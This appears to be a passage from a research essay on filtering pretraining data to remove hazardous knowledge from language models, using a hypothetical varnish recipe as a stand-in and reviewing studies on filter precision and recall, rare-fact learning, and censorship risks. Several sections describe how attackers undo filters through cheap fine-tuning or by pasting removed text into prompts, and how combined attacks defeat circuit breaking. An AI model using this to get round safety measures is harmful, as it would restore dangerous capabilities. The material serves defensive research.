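The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because IFP also describes screening as one of several defences and wants it mainly to buy time until better vaccines and protective equipment arrive. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work on DNA screening full-time, so it matters what the next person works on. Choosing a chokepoint helps with that decision, but it does not justify leaving the other steps unguarded, and Batalis's approach is safer if the chokepoint analysis is wrong.

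To avoid relying on a single safeguard, a filter developer could remove several links, or remove one and add other kinds of protection. The second option usually looks better, because someone who can recover one missing link is more likely to recover another, while a monitor or a check on purchases works differently and can still stop that person. The developer of an open-weight model has no monitor, so it depends more on protections outside the model, such as supplier checks. It also has a stronger case for removing a second link.

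### A chokepoint that held and drew substitutes

Chipmaking equipment is an example of a chokepoint that can last a long time. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has made them commercially. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that this took ASML decades. The company relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components.

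The United States has barred China from buying EUV machines, and Dutch export controls also restrict some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. As of late 2026, no Chinese company has an EUV machine in production, so the EUV ban has held. But Chinese companies have been working on three ways around it.

The quickest workaround is to get more out of older equipment. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine can print finer circuits if the chipmaker exposes the same layer several times. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that this approach has limits, especially as access to DUV machines also tightens.

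Another option is for China to build its own DUV machines. A Chinese start-up began testing a prototype in 2025. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company had begun making them and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five a year with ASML's 130.

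The most ambitious is to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype, but James notes that the prototype had made no chips by August 2026. In October, a Shanghai start-up unveiled an EUV light source, a critical component, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that the light source's reported performance fell far short of commercial needs, and that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them suggested that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

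In June 2026, Low and colleagues forecast that China would make DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. China produced its first domestic DUV machines weeks later, but this does not refute the forecast, because a handful of machines that still need testing is far from commercial scale.

It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency in chips anyway, but they certainly made a domestic machine more valuable. The company now producing DUV machines was founded in 2023 with seven billion yuan of state capital, and its success would give Chinese chipmakers an alternative if Western governments tightened the rules again. James reports that Chinese toolmakers have done much better in etching and deposition, two other stages of chipmaking, than in lithography.

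Lithography has remained a chokepoint because a competitor needs thousands of specialised suppliers and engineers with years of practice, and a complete written description of an EUV machine would supply neither. But someone who learns the varnish's cooking temperature has nothing left to build, so a developer should not expect a missing fact to delay anyone for a decade. The application technique is the closest equivalent to a lithography machine in the varnish chain, because it takes practice.

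### Why knowledge is harder to control than goods

Lithography machines and DNA orders are scarce and traceable. A DNA supplier can record each sale, and a laboratory that has used up its DNA has to order more. A chip factory needs spare parts and servicing for its lithography machines. Every new order gives someone another chance to refuse. Knowledge has none of these properties. It costs almost nothing to copy, and a person who has learned a fact never needs to ask for it again.

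Because information can be copied, one person's success can supply everyone else. Suppose 100 violin makers are each looking for a scarce resin, and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a supply that is only enough for one person. On average, one of them gets the resin. Now suppose each has the same chance of finding the cooking temperature, and whoever finds it posts it online. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it and all 100 then have it, so on average 63 makers end up with the temperature. People with something to hide may be less willing to share, but it takes only one who does. The posted temperature could also enter the next model's training data, so the developer would have to keep the filter up to date.

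Export law mostly exempts published knowledge. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the relevant section of the US rules, excludes unclassified technology and software from control once they are publicly available with no restrictions on sharing them. Libraries, open conferences and public websites count, as does submitting a manuscript to a journal with the intention of publishing it. The EU's main control list (2025) similarly exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Global Affairs Canada lists both exemptions too, along with one for the minimum information needed for a patent application.

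The US rule has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains controlled, and so do files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Although the firearm files are published information, they function much like a physical good, because a user with a suitable machine needs hardly any knowledge of how to make a gun.

Export control assumes that governments can know whom to keep technology from, stop it crossing borders and define what it is. Evans argues that transfers involving no physical object, such as an emailed design, cast doubt on whether technology is excludable at all, meaning whether anyone can keep it from other people.

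Much of what a training data filter removes comes from public web pages, so export law would exempt most of it. Filtering can still be worthwhile because the developer only wants to keep one model from learning the material. The page that names the resin stays online, where a furniture restorer can read it. This makes filtering easier to justify than censorship, and a company can do it without anyone's permission. It also limits the benefit, because a violin maker can still look up the resin. The filter works best against one who doesn't realise that the choice of resin matters and so never searches for it.

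## How precisely can a training filter take out one link?

The published filters target whole topics, but their results still give a developer some idea of how much text a filter has to discard, how much it misses and how easily someone can undo its effect.

### How a two-stage filter works

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest description of a filter for hazardous knowledge. They had about 410 million documents to check, too many for a large language model to read closely, so they first used a test that took little compute and then a more careful one.

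The test that needed little computing was a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues built it from scientific papers about proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that researchers test in place of the dangerous knowledge itself. They had a language model go through about 15,000 of these papers, pick out technical terms that are rare in ordinary writing, and check that each term was related to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A simple program searched every document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training data.

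The careful test was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It estimated the probability that a flagged document contained proxy knowledge, and the filter removed the document if any part of it scored above about 0.01, a very cautious threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the two tests together removed less than 1 per cent of the main collection. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

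The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a smaller collection with more scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the main collection and 9.4 per cent of the smaller one. Their weak filter did the same to the main collection but used the classifier on the smaller one, removing 5.0 per cent. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on about as much science.

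The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both tests of proxy knowledge.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, choosing from four listed answers | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy knowledge, rating each answer without seeing the others | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
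| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The weak filter seems to have removed more proxy knowledge than the standard multiple-choice scores indicate. If a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and guesses otherwise, a score of 43 per cent means that it knows 24 per cent of the answers, and a score of 34 per cent means that it knows 12 per cent. By that measure, the filter halved the model's knowledge. But on the test where the filtered model could not compare the listed answers, its score fell almost to chance, which suggests that much of the remaining 12 per cent was skill at multiple-choice tests.

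O'Brien and colleagues had good reason to suspect this. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent. Three other models all picked the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the questions, so the researchers left those 405 out of the multiple-choice scores in the table.

### Errors in both directions

A filter's recall is the share of target documents it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are on target. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

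The classifier also made odd mistakes. A small random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed included a news report about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The researchers did not measure the error rate on the full training data because that would have required labelling an enormous number of documents with a more reliable method.

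Precision would be far lower for a single link because the target is so rare. Suppose 50 of the 410 million documents state the varnish's cooking temperature. A filter that has a recall of 98 per cent and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand will remove 49 of the 50 along with 410,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.01 per cent.

Removing 410,000 documents would discard only 0.1 per cent of the collection, far less than O'Brien and colleagues discarded. A developer who wants to remove one link can therefore tolerate many false alarms, as long as they are not concentrated on the pages that conservators and furniture restorers need most. The one page that the filter misses is a bigger concern, though its effect depends on how readily the model learns from rare text.

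Choosing a good classifier is also difficult. Chen and colleagues tested six methods on documents that a language model wrote for the comparison. The most accurate was a large model following written instructions, but running it on all the training data would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples was nearly as accurate, so they used it for the first pass.

Chen and colleagues then added the large model as a second check on whatever the small one had flagged. The filtered model's score on harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the artificial test documents were unlike real web pages. If so, a classifier's scores on artificial documents are a poor guide to how it will perform in practice.

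Their best filter, which used the small model alone, lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The drop is less than three percentage points, though, and the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with.

### Further training and the open-book test

An attacker with an open-weight model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens from the same kind of papers they had used to design the filter. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

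O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since the datasets and tests for the proxy knowledge cost more than $200,000 to create.

This protection matters much less for a single link. An attacker who has a text stating the varnish's temperature doesn't need to fine-tune the model, because they can read the temperature themselves or paste it into the prompt. Fine-tuning would help only someone who had many documents and didn't know which page stated the temperature.

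To measure how well filtered models use text in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert on its own and trivial with the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the scrambling safeguard, after pretraining, and it did stop models from using the abstracts. It failed when they also fine-tuned the models, and no combination of defences they tried withstood both attacks at once.

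O'Brien and colleagues add that a user who can search for the right page could simply read it, so the model may not help that user much. This is a fair point when the passage contains the whole answer, but a weaker one for a chain, because a violin maker who looks up the temperature still gets the other three links from the model, as well as advice on combining them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information to replace what they had removed. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the results to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests it raised the models' scores on proxy knowledge. They suspect that the false documents did not agree with one another well enough to form a coherent belief. A single false temperature would be easier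 to keep consistent, but they did not try that.

### Removing words instead of documents

When a useful paper contains one dangerous sentence, a document filter has to either discard the whole paper or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from small models while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

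The study tested two versions of the method. In the first, the model reads the medical words but does not learn to predict them. This keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something from the words as context. In the second, a blank marker replaces each medical word, which hides the word completely but leaves gaps in the text.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge.

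They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filter were more effective in larger models. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

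The method relies on labelling each word correctly, and the right label often depends on the surrounding text. "Virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford's classifier therefore read the text in both directions, yet it still disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When they deliberately added errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more useful text.

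Rathi and Radford also warn that a classifier finds words about medicine, which may not be the words that teach a model the most medicine. A filter for the varnish's temperature could likewise miss a remark about how the mixture smells when it is ready.

Token filtering made the models easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same training, the version with the blank marker refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But the filtered models could not reliably tell one medical specialty from another, so a developer should not expect them to refuse questions about a single link and answer questions about neighbouring links.

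Glarou and Jaggi compared how hard token filtering and document filtering are to undo. They fine-tuned filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Undoing token filtering took only 1.3 to 2.2 times as much text as undoing document filtering, depending on model size. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000, because a model can perform very poorly on a subject and still learn it quickly.

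Glarou and Jaggi's own method also filters by document, but every 50 steps it adds one step that makes the model less likely to predict the medical text that the filter removed. In a model of about one billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. An attacker still needed only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

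The method increased the model's errors on biology questions more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did. Applying it to one link would be difficult, because training a model against a few sentences about varnish might also damage whatever else it learned from them.

### Confining a topic to removable parameters

A third approach allows for some target text getting through the filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a way to confine a model's knowledge of a topic to one small part of the model and delete that part after training. The researchers set aside one of every 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and a small share of the model's other internal units.

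During training, text that a classifier has labelled as belonging to the topic can change only the reserved part of the model. The developer switches that part off for some of the text labelled harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In a model with 64 million parameters, the researchers deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. What the model learned from unlabelled Spanish had mostly gone to the reserved part, because that part was already handling Spanish.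 The share that leaked elsewhere shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In the second test, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter that discarded only biology articles and a strict one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It needed 5 to 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

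Undoing the method took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as undoing the strict filter. Undoing the weak filter took 85 million, and undoing a leading unlearning method took 13 million.

A developer removing one link would want this tolerance of missed copies, but the experiments give little reason to expect it at that scale. Spanish has its own vocabulary and grammar, so a model can easily distinguish it from other text, whereas a sentence that gives the varnish's cooking temperature looks much like any other sentence about heating something. With only a few dozen labelled examples, the model might never learn to store that fact in the reserved part by default. The models were also very small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, without testing whether anyone could use them to complete a task.

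### A selective filter that costs $80 to undo

A recent study of protein language models gives the clearest evidence on narrow filters. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from words. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested that precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and the rest on data passed through filters of different widths. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

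The filters were selective. One test measured how well models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

Narrow filters also weakened predictions of viral proteins more than their size would suggest. Among models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but harmed these predictions only about 1.6 times as much. The narrowest filter already covered the family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted best, so it removed the data that had helped most. Removing some viral families had little effect on how the model handled the others.

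But the lost ability returned almost completely when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. In the most expensive case, this took $47 to $79 of rented computing, excluding the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public. The price rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded, also recovered some of the lost skill on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text.

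Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured predictions about proteins, which are weak evidence of anyone's ability to cause harm. Still, the results suggest that a developer can filter quite narrowly, and that for an open-weight model the benefit lasts only until someone with the missing data and a little money trains the model on that data.

### From a topic to a single link

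A topic filter can succeed without catching everything. If it removes 98 per cent of the text on a subject, the model will be bad at that subject on average, but the average doesn't show which facts survived. A model that has lost nine tenths of what it knew about varnish may still know the cooking temperature, and a model that has lost only the temperature will score almost the same as before on a test of varnish chemistry. So the small drop Chen and colleagues measured is weak evidence against removing one link, and the larger drop O'Brien and colleagues measured is weak evidence for it.

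The same link can also appear in many forms. Most of O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were scientific papers, and they worried that the same knowledge might appear in a news article or a lecture. They had a language model rewrite the papers as articles, lectures and exams, and trained the classifier on those too. The classifier learned only from English text, which they suspect explains some of its mistakes on translation exercises.

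Catching a paraphrase requires a classifier that recognises meaning, and catching a text in another language requires one that can process that language. A table may give the temperature as a number under a heading several rows above, with no mention of varnish nearby. If the number appears in a useful conservation paper, a token filter could blank it out and leave the rest, although the gap would show that a number belongs there.

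In the varnish chain, the additive (Z) is the easiest link to filter, because a search for its name would miss little besides misspellings and translations. Deleting the page that names the resin (W) may leave copies and quotations elsewhere. Removing the temperature (X) requires a filter that takes the surrounding words into account. A filter broad enough to catch every description of the application technique (Y) would also remove much of the writing about applying varnish.

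A filter can therefore remove a link more precisely when the link has a distinctive name, and the link that is hardest to infer may be one of the hardest to filter. Adding a text search to a classifier does not always help much, however. Chen and colleagues added a list of hazardous names to their classifier and saw no consistent benefit, probably because the classifier was already catching the same documents.

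Checking that the filter worked is harder for a link than for a topic. A topic test has hundreds of questions, but a link may have only one answer, and a model given four options will pick the right one by chance a quarter of the time. A developer could ask for the temperature in many ways, without listing options, and compare the answers with those of an unfiltered model. It could also write a few hundred varied statements of the link and count how many get past the filter. Chen and colleagues had trouble with artificial documents, which suggests including as many real ones as possible.

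### How much useful science does a filter remove?

Researchers disagree about whether a filter can make a model safe without making it much less useful to scientists. Pessimists argue that a narrow filter barely reduces dangerous ability, because so much of that ability comes from ordinary chemistry and biology. A filter wide enough to reduce it substantially would have to remove knowledge that researchers use every day. And a model that can search the web could look up whatever the filter removed.

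O'Brien and colleagues' results are more hopeful, since their filters did little harm to general scores. Replacing the deleted documents with harmless science may have helped. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, O'Brien concludes that simple filtering "seems like an effective technique". The thread also includes a concern that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and a reply asking which companies are doing so.

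The two sides may disagree more because they have different models in mind than because they read the evidence differently. A company that monitors its model's use has less to gain from a filter than the developer of an open-weight model. The pessimists are also thinking of highly capable models that can reason and search, but the published experiments used small models and mostly tested recall.

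A developer that runs its own model can avoid part of the trade-off by offering two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and approved users a fully capable one. They found that a developer could add the missing knowledge back fairly efficiently, without training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose the simpler option of letting trusted users' models consult a database of the removed material. The open-book result helps here, although it is a weakness when an attacker supplies the text.

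Removing a single link avoids this dispute only if the link has little use outside the chain. The dispute would arise again over a link that chemists also need for making medicines. The pessimists' point about search tools fully applies here, since looking up one fact is easier than looking up a whole field.

### Precise filters and censorship

A tool that can remove a single dangerous fact can also be used to remove an embarrassing one. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods developers use to make AI safe can equally serve censorship and manipulation. They think researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate misuse of their methods, but they do not want safety research to stop.

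Ball and Hackemann consider filtering the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing power. They also think it has the deepest effects. Keyword filters work well for removing particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints.

Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese AI companies already remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords. A government can also influence models it doesn't control by shaping the text available to them. Ball and Hackemann point to studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, apparently because of the Chinese text in their training data.

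A single-link filter would suit a censor better than a topic filter, because people would soon notice if a model knew no modern history but might never notice if it knew nothing about one particular massacre. The secrecy that protects a single-link filter from attackers would also hide a deletion made for political reasons.

An independent auditor could reduce the risk by reviewing the list in confidence and confirming that every entry concerns a real hazard. Ball and Hackemann call for better auditing of AI models and for competition between them. Competition protects the public from a censor because another company's model may still contain the missing fact, but this also makes a filter less effective against someone trying to build a weapon.

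## Should the rarest link go?

The rarest link in the varnish chain is the resin (W), which only one web page names. A filter has few copies of such a link to find, and deleting them removes little useful text. A model also tends to recall a fact badly when it appears only a few times in the training data, so one missed copy may do little harm.

Removing a common fact can require deleting far more text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 100 trivia questions from each of several frequency bands and deleted every document in a web collection that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. This removed about 30 per cent of the collection.

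They also compared five text collections and found that facts rare in one are usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A link that is rare in one developer's data is therefore probably rare in its rivals' data too, so a user may not get it by switching to another company's model.

### How recall depends on frequency and model size

Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

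In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each time a model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped and then faded. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each encounter than one with 1 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that if the encounters are too far apart, each gain fades before the next one arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts.

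Later experiments support the idea that spacing matters as well as the number of copies. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. The model recalled almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained a smaller model on web text mixed with 20,000 invented biographies. That model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, but recall climbed steeply between about 10 and 100 exposures.

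The two results are consistent, given how much other text the models read. Gu and colleagues' run had 3,000 encounters in 512 billion tokens, or one every 170 million, while Lu and Zhang's had 30 in a billion, or one every 33 million. Gu and colleagues' model also had 16 times as many biographies to learn. They argue that a model with limited storage does best by storing whatever recurs most often and leaving out facts below some minimum frequency.

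That minimum falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues found it to be inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the combined effect of size and frequency in released models. They asked 16 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. This formula fitted the results best:

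score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with 1,000 works, the formula gives 0.08 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.51 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with a million works, it gives 0.25 and 0.81.

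The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Smith and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so S is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears there. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds for numbers or practical techniques. Still, even very large models are weak on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

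The studies differ on how far a larger model can make up for rarity. In Smith and colleagues' formula, doubling a model's size offsets a tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic. In Gu and colleagues' results, it offsets only about a 2.2-fold drop in the frequency of a fact. One likely reason is that a larger literature mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones, as Smith and colleagues point out. Gu and colleagues' figure is therefore the better guide for copies of a single link.

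*Octen-WebGR* (2026) gives a still lower figure for a different task, recalling the web address that matches a search query. A model with 14 billion parameters got 64.3 per cent of its training examples right after seeing each one twice. A model with 0.6 billion got 67.4 per cent after seeing each one 16 times. Being 23 times larger did not quite make up for having an eighth of the exposures. Two exposures can therefore be enough when training concentrates on the material, but it does not concentrate on a fact scattered through web text.

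### What a missed copy costs

But the same relationship means that removing a link gains nothing if it is so rare that the model would never have learned it. Kandpal and colleagues saw this when they trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on the collection after deleting documents from it. The model's accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but on questions that had only a few, it did about as badly as a model trained on everything.

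Larger models can learn from fewer copies, so removing a rare link can reduce their knowledge more than it reduces a smaller model's. But they can also learn more from any copy the filter misses.

Suppose one link appears in 20 documents and another in 20,000, and a filter catches 95 per cent of each. On average, it leaves one copy of the rare link and 1,000 copies of the common one. Suppose a model of a certain size needs 100 copies to learn a link. If Gu and colleagues' relationship holds and the amount of training text stays the same, a model ten times as large needs about 7 copies, and a model a hundred times as large needs one.

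| Model size | Copies needed | Rare link: 20 copies | Rare link after filtering: 1 copy | Common link: 20,000 copies | Common link after filtering: 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Not learned | Not learned | Learned | Learned |
| 10 times larger | 7 | Learned | Not learned | Learned | Learned |
| 100 times larger | 1 | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |

The filter changes the outcome only for the rare link in the middle model. In general, a filter that leaves a twentieth of the copies raises the model size needed to learn a link about 13-fold, whether the link is rare or common. The original model still learns the common link from the remaining copies, so for that link the filter only affects models at least seven times smaller.

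Real learning is more gradual than the table implies, and Gu and colleagues' relationship may not hold for the largest models. But the calculation shows why a filter can look successful on a small test model and fail on the full-sized one.

The filter may also catch every copy of a rare link, an advantage that the average of one missed copy does not show. If the filter has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each of the 20 documents, it has a 36 per cent chance of catching them all and an 8 per cent chance of missing three or more. With 20,000 documents, it will almost certainly miss close to 1,000. It would have to catch 99.995 per cent of them to leave one copy on average.

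The best reason to prefer a rare link is that it may be possible to remove every copy. If no copies remain, a larger model can't learn the link from its training text, although it may still infer it. People can read 20 documents, follow up quotations and reprints, and check the result by hand, which would be impractical with 20,000. However, the filter's misses may not be independent. If it handles German badly and four of the 20 documents are in German, it may well miss all four.

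Experiments with whole topics also suggest that the first few misses matter most. When *Beyond Data Filtering* tested removing Spanish from a model, ordinary filtering quickly became less effective once even a little Spanish got through. When Rathi and Radford introduced labelling errors, the first ones likewise did most of the damage.

Rathi and Radford also warn that although filtering worked better as their models grew, it could work worse in much larger ones. The table shows the same pattern for the rare link, where the filter makes no difference at first, then works, then fails. Nobody has yet measured the model size at which filtering a single fact starts to fail.

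### A weakly held fact may still be there

A model that fails to answer a question may still have stored the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text just before it in the article. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including questions in the opposite direction.

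Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. When the model answered without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering raised its recall of the rare facts by about 20 percentage points.

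This weakens the argument that a leading model will recall a rare link too poorly to be useful. A violin maker who gets a poor answer about the resin might get a better one by letting the model reason for longer or by quoting the text that usually surrounds the fact. Removing a rare link may therefore achieve more than we would expect from simply quizzing the unfiltered model. But even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are probably copied and quoted elsewhere, so these figures do not show that a model would store a fact from a single obscure page that nobody has reproduced.

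### Counting the copies

A developer has to know how rare a link is before choosing it, and the usual methods of counting err in opposite directions. Counting every document that mentions two related things overstates how often the link between them appears. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 such documents by hand, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the associated question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this overcounting may explain why models seem to learn facts more slowly from real text than in controlled experiments. In its tests on models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

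*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that searching for an exact sentence gives only a minimum count, because a reprint with a different quotation mark or line break counts as different text. For the varnish, a search for the one known sentence would miss every paraphrase, while a search for pages that mention both resin and violins would return thousands that never name the right resin.

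How much the wording varies between copies of a link also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained on one repeated sentence struggled to apply the fact or combine it with others, and that training on varied wordings helped. Chang and colleagues found that models generally forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than duplicated ones. Varied copies are also harder for a filter to recognise, so a developer choosing between two equally rare links should usually remove the one whose copies are nearly identical.

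### Rare in the training data, easy to find in the world

The resin is rare only in the training data, since one search may find its page, whereas the application technique (Y) is rare in the world too. A fact printed in hundreds of old handbooks that nobody has put online would also be almost absent from a collection of web pages, yet available in any good library.

Researchers often blur this distinction for convenience. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to decide which facts were rare, and Smith and colleagues used the number of scholarly works. These measures may work well enough when averaged over thousands of facts, but a developer choosing one link needs to check each kind of rarity separately.

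A search tool can remove much of a model's disadvantage on rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy improved most on questions about rare facts and ended up higher there than on questions about common ones. Automatic search helped less than supplying the right passage, but its gains were also largest on rare facts.

### Rare facts can be easy

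People in Kandpal and colleagues' study could read the relevant article, and they were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers suspect this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the articles shorter. A link can likewise be rare because few people have needed it or bothered to write it down.

If two links are otherwise equally hard to recover, the rarer one is the better one to remove, because the filter is more likely to catch every copy of it. But rarity is a poor reason to choose a link that has common substitutes, as the resin might, or one that can be worked out from textbooks. If chemical theory predicted the varnish's cooking temperature, a model that knew enough chemistry could still work it out after a developer deleted the only page that states it.

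## Should the link that is hardest to infer go?

In the varnish chain, the hardest link to infer is the cooking temperature (X), because chemical theory does not predict it. A filter on such a link should keep working as models get better at reasoning, whereas a filter on a link that follows from textbook theory will stop working once models can derive the link.

### Combining links and rebuilding a missing one

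Combining known links and inferring a missing one are different abilities. A model that knows all four links has to combine them to give the violin maker a working recipe. If the developer filters out the temperature, the model can still combine the other three links, but however well it does so, it won't get the temperature that way. It has to infer the temperature from something else it has learned.

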